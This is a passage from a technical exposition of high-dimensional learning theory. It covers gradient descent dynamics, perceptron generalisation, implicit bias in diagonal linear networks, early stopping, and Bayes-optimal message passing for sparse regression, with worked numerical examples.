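DMFT lets d grow at a fixed training time, whereas the replica calculation for ŵ takes the training time to infinity first. The order doesn't matter in the cases where exponential convergence is proved. For any chosen accuracy, there is a time T, the same for all large d, after which the weights are that close to ŵ. The DMFT equations are exact up to time T as d grows, and by then their solution is also close to its limit. The error of ŵ and the limit of the DMFT solution must therefore agree to within any chosen accuracy. The argument also implies that, with a suitably small step size, the number of steps gradient descent needs to reach a given accuracy doesn't grow with d.

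The argument fails if T depends on d, as in unpenalised least squares at α = 1, where fitting all the noise takes a time of order d². In other problems, learning begins only after a time of order log d. Celentano and colleagues point to later papers that use their theorem as a tool in such cases, but the theorem alone doesn't cover times that depend on d.

Letting λ go to zero after training can also give a different result from training without a penalty, as in least squares with fewer samples than parameters. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the same can happen in a non-convex model. Its long-time DMFT equations still agree with a replica-symmetric calculation, and every local minimum of the loss it studies is global. When a loss has local minima that are not global, gradient flow may end somewhere other than the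 replica-symmetric fixed point (see the section on non-convex losses).

Han (2025), in *Long-Time Dynamics and Universality of Nonconvex Gradient Descent*, follows gradient descent for longer by assuming many samples per parameter. He compares it with gradient descent on the average loss over infinitely many Gaussian inputs, whose path can be described completely by two numbers per step. The distance between the two paths is at most of order the larger of 1/√α and 1/√d, times logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the number of steps. In general, that last factor can grow exponentially with the number of steps, so the guarantee lasts for a number of steps proportional to log d. If gradient descent on the average loss converges, the guarantee can last until the end of training.

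At fixed α, though, this bound doesn't shrink as d grows, so it can't replace DMFT in the proportional limit. According to Han, DMFT with α of order 1 is known to hold only for a bounded or very slowly growing number of steps, and when it holds for longer is still an open question.

### Estimating the error during training

The DMFT equations contain the teacher and the noise, which nobody knows in practice. Han and Xu (2024), in *Gradient Descent Inference in Empirical Risk Minimization*, found a way to use them with real data. In the equation for one sample, ε + ζ(t) is the residual the sample would have if the student had not trained on it, and its mean square is the generalisation error. Moving the memory term to the other side gives

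ε + ζ(t) = r(t) + ∫ G(t,s) ℓ′(r(s)) ds.

Every quantity on the right-hand side except G is available during training, and their algorithm estimates the discrete version of G at each step of gradient descent.

In the two-step example, the training error after the first step is 0.42. The corrected residual is r(1) + 0.2r(0), and its mean square is

0.42 + 0.04 × 1.25 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.71,

where 0.6 is the covariance of r(0) and r(1). This is the true generalisation error, q + σ² = 0.46 + 0.25. For the square loss at the end of training, the correction multiplies the residual by 1 + g, which is the shortcut to leave-one-out cross-validation from ridge regression. Earlier in training no single factor of this kind is enough, because the residuals are still changing. A practitioner could use the corrected residuals to decide when to stop without setting data aside.

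Han and Xu prove that the estimate is consistent for a broad class of losses, including non-convex ones, and for inputs that need not be Gaussian. The theory also covers other penalties, with a proximal step after each gradient step. By inverting the equation for one weight in the same way, they obtain corrected weights that equal the teacher's weights times a known or estimable factor, plus Gaussian noise. For linear regression the factor is 1 whatever the loss and penalty, so the corrected weights give confidence intervals for the teacher's weights at any step of training. For logistic regression one has to estimate the factor numerically. Fitting the yes-or-no labels with the square loss took much less computation than using the logistic loss and gave similar intervals.

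## Learning a perceptron

In classification, the teacher returns a class instead of a number. The simplest case is the teacher perceptron introduced by Gardner and Derrida, which gives each input x the label y = sign(x·w*), either +1 or −1. The student predicts sign(x·w), and its generalisation error is the probability that it mislabels a new sample. The inputs in this section are Gaussian, and the labels have no noise until the last part.

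Only the direction of w affects this error. Let θ be the angle between the student's and the teacher's weights. Both labels depend only on the part of the input that lies in the plane of w and w*, and this part points in every direction of the plane with equal probability. The labels differ when it falls in one of two opposite wedges of angle θ, which together cover a fraction 2θ/2π of the circle. Therefore

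generalisation error = θ/π.

A student orthogonal to the teacher has an error of ½, the same as guessing. The excess error q is less useful here, because doubling w changes q without changing any prediction. The relevant order parameters are m = ŵ·w*/d and Q = |ŵ|²/d, which give the angle through cos θ = m/√Q.

### The predicted errors

Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues (2020), in *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons*, proved equations for the limiting error of convex losses with a ridge penalty, using Gordon's inequality as in the proofs for regression. These equations are the same as the replica ones. They compared the square loss ½(y − x·w)², the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−y x·w)) and the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y x·w) of support vector machines.

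The earlier ridge formulas are enough for the square loss. As in the kernel example with random labels, the part of the label that no linear function can fit acts as noise, and the best penalty comes to λ = π/2 − 1 ≈ 0.571 for every α. Aubin and colleagues first found this value numerically. Without a penalty, and for α above 1,

tan²θ = (π/2 − 1)/(α − 1).

For large α, the error is about 0.2405/√α, with or without a penalty. It falls this slowly because the non-linear remainder persists however many samples there are.

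With a vanishing penalty, the logistic and hinge losses both lead to the maximum-margin direction. If we scale a weight vector so that |w|²/d = 1, its margin κ is the smallest value of y x·w in the training set, and the maximum-margin solution makes κ as large as possible. Take a new sample and write u = y x·w for its margin under this student and v = |x·w*| for its margin under the teacher. The equations then reduce to

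sin²θ = α E[(κ − u)₊²],

sin²θ cos θ = α E[(κ − u)₊ (v − u cos θ)],

where (a)₊ is a if a is positive and 0 otherwise. As in the cavity argument, u is the margin before the student fits the sample, and fitting raises it to κ if it was lower. For large α, the solution has κ ≈ 1/α and an error of about 0.5005/α.

The Bayes-optimal student averages over all weight vectors that reproduce every label. For large α, its angle satisfies sin θ ≈ 1/(kα) with k ≈ 0.721, so its error is about 0.4417/α. Solving the equations at finite α gives the following errors.

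| α | Bayes-optimal | Maximum margin | Ridge, best penalty | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.4% | 26.6% | 25.7% | 50% |
| 2 | 17.5% | 18.8% | 18.6% | 20.6% |
| 5 | 8.4% | 9.4% | 11.3% | 11.5% |
| 10 | 4.4% | 4.9% | 7.8% | 7.9% |

Ridge regression does slightly better than maximum margin with little data, but soon does worse as the data grows. According to the large-α formulas, reaching 1% error requires about 44 samples per parameter for the Bayes-optimal student, 50 for maximum margin and 580 for ridge regression.

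Logistic regression is a convex problem, and with the best ridge penalty its error comes within about 10⁻⁵ of the Bayes-optimal error, so the first column of the table describes it too. The best penalty shrinks towards zero as α grows. If the penalty stays fixed, the error no longer falls as 1/α. In simulations with 1,000 parameters, averaged over 20 runs, the measured errors matched the predictions very closely.

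Standard learning theory does much worse on this problem. Bounds that hold uniformly over all weight vectors guarantee only a rate of 1/√α. The margin-based bound that Aubin and colleagues tested grows as √α, so it gives no useful guarantee when data are plentiful.

Logistic regression does well here because a linear student can represent the teacher. When the label depends on whether |x·w*| exceeds a threshold, logistic regression does no better than guessing, whereas the Bayes-optimal error falls once α exceeds about 1.39.

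### Weights that never settle

The noiseless perceptron's data are always linearly separable, because w* itself classifies every sample correctly. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out what gradient descent then does with the unpenalised logistic loss L(w) = Σ ℓ(y x·w). For any finite w,

−w*·∇L(w) = Σ |ℓ′(y x·w)| y x·w* > 0.

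The gradient is therefore nonzero at every finite w, so the loss has no finite minimiser. With a small enough step size, gradient descent still makes the gradient tend to zero. This requires every margin y x·w to go to infinity, so the loss tends to zero while the weights grow without bound.

To find their direction, note that the logistic loss is close to e^(−y x·w) when the margins are large. Gradient flow is then

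dw/dt = Σ y x e^(−y x·w).

The samples with the smallest margins, the support vectors, soon dominate this sum. Let ŵ be the shortest vector with y x·ŵ ≥ 1 on every training sample. It points in the maximum-margin direction, and the conditions for this constrained minimum say that

ŵ = Σ a y x,

with a coefficient a ≥ 0 for each sample that can be non-zero only for support vectors. Now try the solution w = ŵ log t + ρ, with ρ constant. The left side of the flow equation is ŵ/t. On the right, each support vector contributes y x e^(−y x·ρ)/t, and the other samples contribute terms that fall faster than 1/t. The two sides balance if e^(−y x·ρ) = a for every support vector.

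Soudry and colleagues prove that for almost every separable dataset and any initial weights, the weights w(t) after t steps equal ŵ log t plus a bounded remainder, where ŵ points in the maximum-margin direction. The loss then falls as 1/t, but the difference between the student's direction and the maximum-margin direction falls only as 1/log t. Halving that difference requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

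The initial weights affect only the bounded remainder, so their effect on the direction vanishes over time. In least squares with fewer samples than parameters, by contrast, their effect is permanent. The choice of algorithm still matters, since in one of the paper's examples the optimiser Adam did not converge to the maximum-margin direction. Follow-up work found that, for the exponential loss, rescaling the gradient as the loss shrinks improves the convergence rate to about log t/√t.

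The test loss can be misleading during this slow drift. Any test sample that the maximum-margin solution misclassifies adds a loss that grows in proportion to log t, even while the error rate improves. In a convolutional network that Soudry and colleagues trained on CIFAR10, the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 between 50 and 4,000 passes through the data, while the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. They recommend using the error rate, not the loss, to decide when to stop training.

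### What it means to reach the optimum here

The training loss has no minimiser, so gradient descent can't reach one. The loss approaches its lower limit of zero and the direction of the weights converges, but the weights themselves do not.

The generalisation error converges to the replica prediction for maximum margin, but the theorem applies to a fixed dataset as training time grows. The constant in front of 1/log t depends on the dataset, so the theorem doesn't establish how long training must last when d is large. The prediction of 4.9% at α = 10 is correct in the limit but may not describe any run of practical length.

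Stopping gradient descent earlier can raise or lower the error. From zero weights, the first small step points along Σ y x, which gives tan²θ = π/(2α), or an error of 12.0% at α = 10. Logistic regression gives the same direction when its ridge penalty is very large, and the maximum-margin direction as the penalty approaches zero. At the best penalty between these extremes, its error is about 4.4%. If gradient descent takes a similar path between the same two directions, stopping at the right time gives a slightly lower error than training to the end, and stopping very early gives a much higher one.

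We only partly know how similar the paths are. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) compares t steps of size η with the ridge penalty 1/(ηt) on the same loss. It proves that the two weight vectors are at most 45° apart for any smooth convex loss. This bound is too loose to settle the question here, since an angle of 45° corresponds to an error of 25%. Paik and colleagues found much closer agreement in experiments that included logistic regression.

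Training to convergence does not give the Bayes-optimal error either. For large α, the maximum-margin error stays about 13% above it. The best ridge penalty removes almost all of this gap, and Aubin and colleagues removed it completely with an optimal loss and penalty like those described earlier for regression.

### Adding a small penalty

A ridge penalty λ gives the logistic loss a finite minimiser and restores exponential convergence at a rate of at least λ. The curvature of the logistic loss is at most ¼, so the largest curvature of the objective is at most about ¼(1 + √α)² + λ. With α = 10 and λ = 0.01, gradient descent therefore takes at most about 3,000 steps to reduce the distance to the minimiser a thousandfold, in any dimension.

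The penalty does not get gradient descent to the maximum-margin solution any faster. When λ is small, the balance between the penalty and the support vectors makes the minimiser's length grow only as log(1/λ), so its direction is still off by order 1/log(1/λ). Gradient descent takes a time of order 1/λ to reach this minimiser, and unpenalised gradient flow gets about as close to the maximum-margin direction in that time. The advantage of the penalty is that gradient descent reaches a definite target quickly, and with a well-chosen λ this target also generalises better.

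Wu, Marion and Bartlett (2025) prove in *Large Stepsizes Accelerate Gradient Descent for Regularized Logistic Regression* that larger steps can speed up gradient descent when the data are separable and λ is very small. With the penalty added to the average loss instead of the sum, a step size of about 1/√λ reduces the number of steps from order 1/λ to order 1/√λ. The objective may go up and down at first, and this seems to be necessary for the speedup, because in an example with two samples, any run in which the objective never rises needs almost 1/λ steps.

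Without a penalty, the gain can be even larger. *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (Gong and Li, 2026) shows that gradient descent with a constant step size of 1/ε reduces the training loss to ε in a number of steps that grows only as a power of log(1/ε). But the theorem doesn't bound the error in the direction of the weight vector, which determines the test error. The exponent also depends on the margin of a unit weight vector. This margin shrinks as 1/√d in the proportional limit, so the exponent grows at least in proportion to d and the bound is of little use for large random problems.

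### Stopping early with noisy labels

Stopping early matters more when some labels are wrong. If there are at least as many parameters as samples, the training data are still separable, and unpenalised gradient descent ends up fitting the wrong labels too. Wu and colleagues study this case with labels drawn from a logistic model, so that y = 1 has probability 1/(1 + e^(−x·w*)). They rely on an inequality for gradient descent from zero with a small enough step size. With L now the average training loss, it says that for any weight vector u,

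L(w_t) + |w_t − u|²/(2ηt) ≤ L(u) + |u|²/(2ηt).

Suppose training stops as soon as the loss falls to L(u). One step earlier the loss was at least L(u), so the weights w at that step satisfied |w − u| ≤ |u| by the inequality and were therefore at most twice as long as u. If we choose u close to the teacher, the stopped student fits the data about as well as the teacher does, with weights of comparable length.

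With a suitable stopping time, the student's predicted probabilities approach the true ones as n grows. If training continues, the test loss goes to infinity and the predicted probabilities remain wrong. When the teacher depends on few directions and the number of parameters is of order n log n, every linear classifier that fits all the training labels also has an error rate at least of order 1/√(log n) above the optimum. Reducing this excess to a small ε would take a number of samples exponential in 1/ε², whereas stopped gradient descent needs only polynomially many under weak conditions.

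*Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (Buna, Liu and Rebeschini, 2026) studies a related model in which the inputs form two Gaussian clusters, one per class, and a fraction of the labels is flipped. If the input variances along successive directions fall as i^(−2a), with a > ½, the excess error rate of the student trained by stopped gradient descent falls as n^(−2a/(2a+1)), which is n^(−2/3) for a = 1. No classifier can achieve a faster rate for the hardest positions of the clusters. For classifiers that fit all the training labels, the excess is at least of order n/d when d is much larger than n, however fast the variances fall.

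They also ran gradient descent on 972 samples with 3,888 parameters and a tenth of the labels flipped. The test error fell and then rose as the student came closer to fitting every label.

Buna and colleagues' rule stops training when the weight vector is four times as long as that of the best linear classifier, a length that nobody knows in practice. They therefore present the theorem as proof that a good stopping time exists. Rules that find one from the data are best understood for regression, where training and testing use the same loss.

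## Diagonal linear networks

With fewer samples than parameters, gradient descent on w, started from zero, converges to the perfect fit with the smallest |w|. If the weights in w are functions of other parameters, and gradient descent adjusts those instead, it can converge to a different perfect fit, even though the model can represent the same predictors.

The standard example is the diagonal linear network. It still predicts the label as x·w, but each weight is a difference of two squares,

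w = ½(u² − v²),

and training adjusts the numbers u and v, one pair per weight. Drawn as a two-layer network, it connects each hidden unit to a single input, so its weight matrix is diagonal. The square loss is convex in w but not in u and v. For example, the pairs (u, v) and (−u, v) give the same predictor, while their midpoint (0, v) gives a different one that may fit much worse.

Some papers write each weight as a product w = uv instead. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, recall that the two forms are equivalent if the squares start from u = v = c and the product starts from u = √2c and v = 0. Both then start at w = 0, and c sets the size of the initial parameters.

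### Which perfect fit gradient flow selects

Let p = Σ x r be the pull of the data on one weight, where r is a sample's residual and the sum runs over the samples. By the chain rule, gradient flow on the square loss gives

du/dt = up and dv/dt = −vp.

The product uv therefore never changes. It starts at c² and stays there, which makes it possible to eliminate u and v:

dw/dt = (u² + v²)p = 2√(w² + c⁴) p.

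In ordinary linear regression, dw/dt is p. Here, p is multiplied by a speed for each weight, which increases with the weight's size. If c is large, all speeds are close to 2c² and the weights follow the same path as in linear regression, only faster. If c is small, a weight near zero barely moves, but it speeds up as it grows.

Dividing by the square root and integrating over the whole of training gives

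arcsinh(w/c²) = Σ x m, with m = 2∫ r dt for each sample.

This has the form of the condition for a constrained minimum. To minimise a sum of convex penalties J(w) among all perfect fits, the derivative of J at each weight must equal Σ x m for some set of multipliers m, one per sample. The penalty whose derivative is arcsinh(w/c²) is

J(w) = w arcsinh(w/c²) − √(w² + c⁴) + c².

Gradient flow therefore converges to the perfect fit with the smallest total J. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) proved this in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* for any dataset on which training reaches zero loss.

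When every weight is much smaller than c², J is close to w²/(2c²), and the selected solution has the smallest ℓ2 norm, |w|. When a weight is much larger than c², J is close to

|w| (log(2|w|/c²) − 1).

As c goes to zero, the logarithm becomes nearly the same for all such weights. Training then selects the solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm (the sum of the weights' absolute values), as the LASSO does when its penalty goes to zero. Researchers call training with large initial parameters "lazy" and training with small ones "rich".

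### Two weights and one sample

Suppose the only sample has input (1, 2) and label 2. Every perfect fit then satisfies w₁ + 2w₂ = 2. The one with the smallest ℓ2 norm is (0.4, 0.8), and the one with the smallest ℓ1 norm is (0, 1), which uses only the larger input. The selection rule says that

w₁ = c² sinh(m) and w₂ = c² sinh(2m),

and m follows from the condition that the fit is perfect.

| Initial size c | w₁ | w₂ | ℓ1 norm |
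|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.400 | 0.800 | 1.200 |
| 1 | 0.379 | 0.811 | 1.189 |
| 0.3 | 0.192 | 0.904 | 1.096 |
| 0.1 | 0.069 | 0.965 | 1.035 |
| 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.996 | 1.004 |

The loss gradient with respect to w₂ is always twice that with respect to w₁. When c is small, both weights first grow roughly exponentially, w₂ at twice the rate of w₁, so w₂ fits the label while w₁ is still negligible.

For small c, w₁ is about 0.7c, so a moderately small start is enough here. If the two input values are closer together, the start may need to be far smaller. With input (1, 1.1) and label 1.1, the ℓ1 solution is still (0, 1), but the ratio of w₁ to w₂ is about (c²/2)^(1/11). Reducing that ratio to 0.1 requires an initial size of about 0.000004. A general theorem by Woodworth and colleagues guarantees a solution close to the smallest ℓ2 norm once c is polynomially large, but close to the smallest ℓ1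 norm only when c is exponentially small. They suggest that this may explain why experiments with related models have had trouble showing the rich limit.

The choice between the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms matters most when the teacher is sparse. If k of the teacher's d weights are non-zero, the solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm can generalise well from on the order of k log d samples, whereas the solution with the smallest ℓ2 norm needs on the order of d. Preferring sparse solutions has no such advantage when the teacher has many weights of similar size.

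Other starting points and architectures change the penalty. *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* (2023) notes that if the initial sizes of different weights go to zero at different rates, the limiting penalty is a weighted ℓ1 norm. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) shows that the penalty depends on the relative size of the two layers as well as their overall size. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that in networks with more layers, vanishingly small initial parameters lead to a modified ℓ1 norm.

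### The whole training path

The selection rule doesn't give the test error or the training time. Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026), in *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks*, derive both from dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT) in the proportional limit. They measure time so that, with very many samples per parameter, a weight follows

dw/dt = −√(w² + c⁴)(w − w*).

With large initial parameters, the network behaves like linear regression and fits the data in a time of order 1/c². If there are fewer samples than parameters and the teacher is sparse, the solution it reaches generalises poorly. Without weight decay, the network stays at this solution.

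Weight decay adds a ridge penalty on u and v. Since u² + v² is at least 2|w|, with equality when u or v is zero, this amounts to an ℓ1 penalty on w once training has finished. Weight decay also makes the product uv shrink as c²e^(−λt), where λ is the strength of the decay, so the network gradually loses the effect of its large initial weights. It moves quickly to the LASSO solution at a time of about 2 log(c)/λ. With c = 10 and λ = 0.1, the network fits the data after a time of order 0.01 but starts to generalise only at around t = 46. Nishiyama and Imaizumi connect this delay to "grokking", in which a network suddenly generalises long after it has fitted its training data.

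With small initial parameters, training starts with a plateau, which they call the search phase. The weights are still of order c², so the loss hardly changes, but each weight grows exponentially at a rate set by the pull on it. In the descent phase that follows, the weights reach their full size one after another. With very many samples and no weight decay, a weight with teacher value w* does so at about

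t = 2 log(1/c)/|w*|.

For c = 0.01, the network takes until about t = 3 to learn a teacher weight of 3 and until about t = 9 to learn a teacher weight of 1. Squaring c, to 0.0001, doubles both times. With fewer samples, the initial gradient for a weight also contains noise of variance (1 + σ²)/α, so some irrelevant weights start growing early too.

For the end of training without weight decay, the DMFT equations reduce to a problem with one weight. For α below 1 it reads

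w + R arcsinh(w/c²) = w* + τz, with τ² = (q + σ²)/α.

Here z is again a standard Gaussian variable, and R is set so that the average slope of w, as a function of the noisy measurement w* + τz, equals α. This function is the proximal map of the penalty J with scale R, so the equations have the same form as those for other convex penalties. DMFT thus recovers the selection rule and also predicts the error.

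Suppose there are α = 0.5 samples per parameter, no label noise, and a teacher with a tenth of its weights non-zero. When the initial scale c is large, the error is q = 1 − α = 0.5. As c goes to zero, q falls to zero, because gradient descent then approaches the solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm, which recovers such a teacher exactly when there are more than about 0.33 samples per parameter.

The lower error comes with slower training, and the initial plateau is only part of the reason. For α below 1 and no weight decay, the training loss eventually falls as e^(−2γt), and the rate γ always decreases as c decreases. For large c, γ is about c²(1 − 1/√α)², the rate of linear regression with time rescaled, and it goes to zero as c does. One reason is that a sparse solution may have fewer sizeable weights than there are samples. Those weights alone can't remove every pattern of residuals, so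 weights near zero have to remove the rest, and they move very slowly.

Nishiyama and Imaizumi tested the theory on networks with 500 parameters whose teacher had a tenth of its weights equal to 1 and the rest zero. The simulations agreed closely with the predicted errors and convergence rates. On gene-expression data with 100 samples and 200 features, the final errors also matched the predictions. The convergence rates did not, although they still fell as the initial size decreased.

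The derivations of the DMFT equations and the long-time limit are heuristic. The paper proves the DMFT equations only for a modified network that cuts off very large parameters, and only over a fixed training time. For a fixed c, the predicted times don't depend on d, so gradient flow needs no more time in a larger problem of the same kind.

### From the selection rule to a replica prediction

A replica calculation on the training loss alone can't tell the perfect fits apart except by their volume. Once the selection rule is known, though, one can add it to the objective. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* does this by minimising

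(1/2λ) Σ (y − x·w)² + Σ J(w)

and letting λ go to zero. As with a vanishing ridge penalty, the minimiser is then the perfect fit with the smallest total penalty. The objective is convex in w, so the replica method handles it like any other convex regression problem.

The paper studies a network that trains on two tasks in turn. Each weight is the difference of two products, and each product multiplies a first-layer factor by a second-layer factor. After pretraining, the first-layer factors keep their size, but the second layer is reset so that the network predicts zero again. The network then trains on the second task, which has fewer samples and may use some of the same features as the first.

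If the first-layer factors of a weight start the second task at a and the second-layer factors at b, the penalty is J with c² replaced by a² + b². After pretraining, a is large for the features pretraining used, so the second task penalises these features less. In the paper's main example, pretraining uses a tenth of the features, with weights of ±3.16. If the factors in both layers are small and equal in magnitude before pretraining, and the second layer is reset to zero after it, a² + b² is about 3.16 for a used feature and 0.002 for an unused one. The penalty for a weight of 3.16 in the second task is then about fifteen times as large for an unused feature as for a used one.

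The replica formula has the same one-weight form as the equations that Nishiyama and Imaizumi obtained from the training path, except that each weight's pretraining history determines its penalty. The excess error is an average over all types of weight.

The paper tested the formula on networks with 5,000 parameters, trained on noiseless labels with α between 0.01 and 0.5 and 14 random seeds, and the results supported the predictions. In the main comparisons, each network started the second task from the calculated end state of perfect pretraining, so these runs tested only the second stage. The numerical solutions of the replica equations were the same whether α was increased or decreased in steps, so there was no sign of competing solutions.

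The predictions show a trade-off between reusing features and favouring sparse solutions. If the second layer starts pretraining larger than the first, the first layer learns less, and the network relies less on old features in the second task. This raises the error when both tasks use the same tenth of the features, but lowers it when the second task needs only a tenth of the first task's features, because the network has to discard most of what it learned.

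The paper also reports experiments with the image classifier ResNet-18, trained first on 98 classes of CIFAR-100 and then on the remaining two. Making the initial weights of the earlier layers smaller generally improved results in the second stage, as the theory suggests. The replica formula doesn't apply to such networks, so these results support the theory only qualitatively.

### When the steps are not small

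The selection rule relies on uv staying constant, which is exactly true only for gradient flow. A gradient descent step of size η multiplies u by 1 + ηp and v by 1 − ηp, so

uv ← (1 − η²p²) uv.

With small steps, the logarithm of uv changes over training by about −η∫p² dt, which shrinks in proportion to η. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut prove a bound of this kind for networks of any depth, for full and stochastic gradient descent. Earlier results for deep diagonal networks required exponentially small steps.

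Large steps can change the solution noticeably. The product uv shrinks more for weights with strong gradients, which has the same effect as a smaller initial size and increases the penalty on them. These are often the weights that are nonzero in the teacher, so the result can be less sparse. *Mind the Drift* (Sanyal, Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) identifies a second effect, which can strengthen or offset the first. Large steps add a term to the penalty that is linear in w and favours one sign for each weight. This term builds up while the gradients keep their signs and largely cancels once training starts to oscillate, whereas uv keeps shrinking.

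In this regime the penalty depends on every gradient along the path, so it can't be written into the objective in advance. Predicting the final error with the replica method would first require predicting the path, for example using DMFT with finite steps.

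## Sparse regression with a known prior

Neither ridge regression nor the LASSO reaches the lowest possible error when most teacher weights are zero. In the earlier example, with α = 2, σ² = 0.25 and a tenth of the teacher weights non-zero, the best ridge penalty gives an excess error of 0.175 and the best LASSO penalty gives 0.043. If the distributions of the teacher weights (the prior) and the noise are known, the posterior mean can be used instead, and the replica method predicts an excess error of 0.025 for it.

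Computing the posterior mean directly requires summing over every possible set of non-zero weights, and the number of sets grows exponentially with d. But an efficient algorithm reaches the predicted error in this example. With fewer samples and weaker noise, no known algorithm of the usual kinds reaches it for a range of α.

### The teacher as a posterior sample

A replica calculation normally has to track how much a copy overlaps with itself, with another copy and with the teacher. If the student knows the true prior and noise, a single number is enough. *Probabilistic Reconstruction in Compressed Sensing* (2012) derives this from Bayes' rule. Drawing the teacher from the prior and then the labels given the teacher produces the same joint distribution as drawing the labels from their overall distribution and then the teacher from the posterior given those labels. Given the data, the teacher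 is therefore another posterior sample, so a student's sample overlaps with the teacher as much as with a second sample. Physicists call this identity the Nishimori condition.

Let p = w₁·w₂/d be the overlap of two independent posterior samples. The overlap of a sample with the teacher is then also p, and the mean square of a sample's weights is 1, like the teacher's. The posterior mean ŵ is the average of many samples, so |ŵ|²/d and ŵ·w*/d both equal p, and its excess error is

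q = 1 − 2p + p = 1 − p.

A single sample has error 1 − 2p + 1 = 2q. This is why a random posterior draw had twice the error of the posterior mean in ridge regression.

### A potential with one variable

With one order parameter left, the replica formula becomes a minimum over a single variable. Define

Φ(q) = I(τ²) + ½α[log(1 + q/σ²) − q/(q + σ²)], with τ² = (q + σ²)/α.

Here I(τ²) is the mutual information between one teacher weight w* and the noisy measurement w* + τz, or how much the measurement reduces uncertainty about the weight. The minimum of Φ over q between 0 and 1 is the information per weight that all the labels together give about the teacher, and the q at that minimum is the Bayes-optimal excess error.

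Differentiating Φ gives

Φ′(q) = α[q − mmse(τ²)]/(2(q + σ²)²),

where mmse(τ²) is the mean squared error of the posterior mean of w* given w* + τz. At a stationary point, then,

q = mmse((q + σ²)/α).

For a Gaussian teacher, mmse(τ²) = τ²/(1 + τ²), and the solution is the error of ridge regression with λ = σ². In the sparse example the equation has one solution, q = 0.025, about twice the error of 0.013 that least squares reaches when restricted to the truly non-zero weights.

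### How the formula was proved

In *The Replica-Symmetric Prediction for Compressed Sensing with Gaussian Matrices is Exact*, Reeves and Pfister (2016) add one sample at a time. Given the earlier data, a new label differs from the student's best prediction by noise of variance σ² plus an error of variance q. If that error is close to Gaussian, the new label provides ½ log(1 + q/σ²) of information. They prove this for almost every α, and also prove that q satisfies the fixed-point equation above.

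When the equation has several solutions, these two facts don't determine which one is correct. Reeves and Pfister settle this by using the total information, which is known at very large α and must equal the sum of the contributions from all the samples. If the error jumped from one solution to another at the wrong α, the sum would not match the known value. The argument works for priors with at most one such jump, a condition one can check numerically.

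*Mutual Information and Optimality of Approximate Message-Passing in Random Linear Estimation* (Barbier, Macris and colleagues, 2017) varies the noise instead, for teacher weights that take finitely many values. Information falls as the noise grows, at a rate that depends on the Bayes-optimal error. An AMP algorithm's error can't be below the Bayes-optimal error, so it limits how fast the information can fall. This gives a lower bound on the information, and a separate argument shows that the minimum of Φ is an upper bound. The two bounds agree as long as AMP ends at the lowest minimum. For noise levels where it doesn't, the proof changes the design of the inputs so that AMP always ends there.

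The proof for generalised linear models by Barbier and colleagues gradually replaces the samples with direct noisy measurements of the individual weights and tracks the change in information. One term in this change depends on how much the overlap between a posterior sample and the teacher fluctuates. The Nishimori condition helps to show that these fluctuations vanish once the student has a tiny amount of extra information about the teacher. The proof then cancels the term by adjusting the replacement rate to the current overlap. It needs neither an algorithm nor a limit on the number of jumps. The inputs need independent entries with a finite third moment, but they don't have to be Gaussian.

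### Bayes-optimal AMP

Bayes-optimal AMP replaces the soft thresholding in the LASSO version with the posterior mean of a weight given its noisy measurement h. If a fraction ρ of the teacher weights are non-zero and Gaussian with variance 1/ρ, the posterior mean is

P(h) h/(1 + ρτ²),

where P(h) is the probability that the weight is non-zero:

P(h) = 1/(1 + ((1 − ρ)/ρ) √(1 + 1/(ρτ²)) e^(−h²/(2τ²(1 + ρτ²)))).

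Unlike soft thresholding, this function leaves large measurements nearly unchanged and shrinks small ones almost to zero. Its average slope replaces the fraction of non-zero weights in the algorithm's correction term.

State evolution gives the error after each step:

qₜ₊₁ = mmse((qₜ + σ²)/α), starting from q₀ = 1.

In the example, the excess error falls from 1 to 0.129, 0.035 and 0.026, and settles at 0.025. The fixed points of this recursion are the stationary points of Φ. The formula for Φ′ implies that the error keeps falling while Φ slopes down towards smaller q, so AMP stops at the first stationary point below q = 1.

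Gradient descent could in principle end at the same weights, because they are a stationary point of the square loss with a suitable penalty. For a sparse prior, however, that penalty is not convex.

### Two minima and the hard phase

AMP reaches the Bayes-optimal error if it stops at the lowest minimum of Φ. Barbier and colleagues prove this for linear regression with the class of priors they consider. When Φ has a second, lower minimum at a smaller q, AMP stops before reaching it, and the problem is in its hard phase.

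For example, take the same sparse teacher with only 0.18 samples per parameter and noise of variance 0.0001. Solving the fixed-point equation gives three stationary points:

| Excess error q | Shape of Φ |
|---|---|
| 0.45 | higher minimum, where AMP stops |
| 0.025 | maximum |
| 0.00018 | lower minimum, the Bayes-optimal error |

Φ is about 0.03 lower at the last point than at the first. In high dimension, this difference puts almost all the posterior probability near the teacher, yet AMP ends with an error thousands of times larger than the optimal error. If prior information brought the student's initial error below 0.025, AMP would reach the lower minimum.

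The boundaries of the hard phase are easiest to find when the noise is very weak. If q is about as small as σ², each weight is measured very precisely. Only the non-zero weights then carry much information, and Φ is about ½ρ log(1/σ²). If q is of order 1, the second term of Φ dominates and gives about ½α log(1/σ²). The small error therefore gives the lower Φ when α > ρ, which is consistent with needing at least as many equations as non-zero unknowns.

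AMP needs more data because its error must fall at every step. Without noise, this requires mmse(τ²) < ατ² at every τ² the algorithm reaches. When a tenth of the weights are non-zero, solving this condition numerically gives α > 0.208. Exact recovery is possible in principle from α = 0.1, so the hard phase runs from 0.1 to 0.208. Minimising the sum of absolute weights needed α of about 0.33, so knowing the prior removes only part of the gap.

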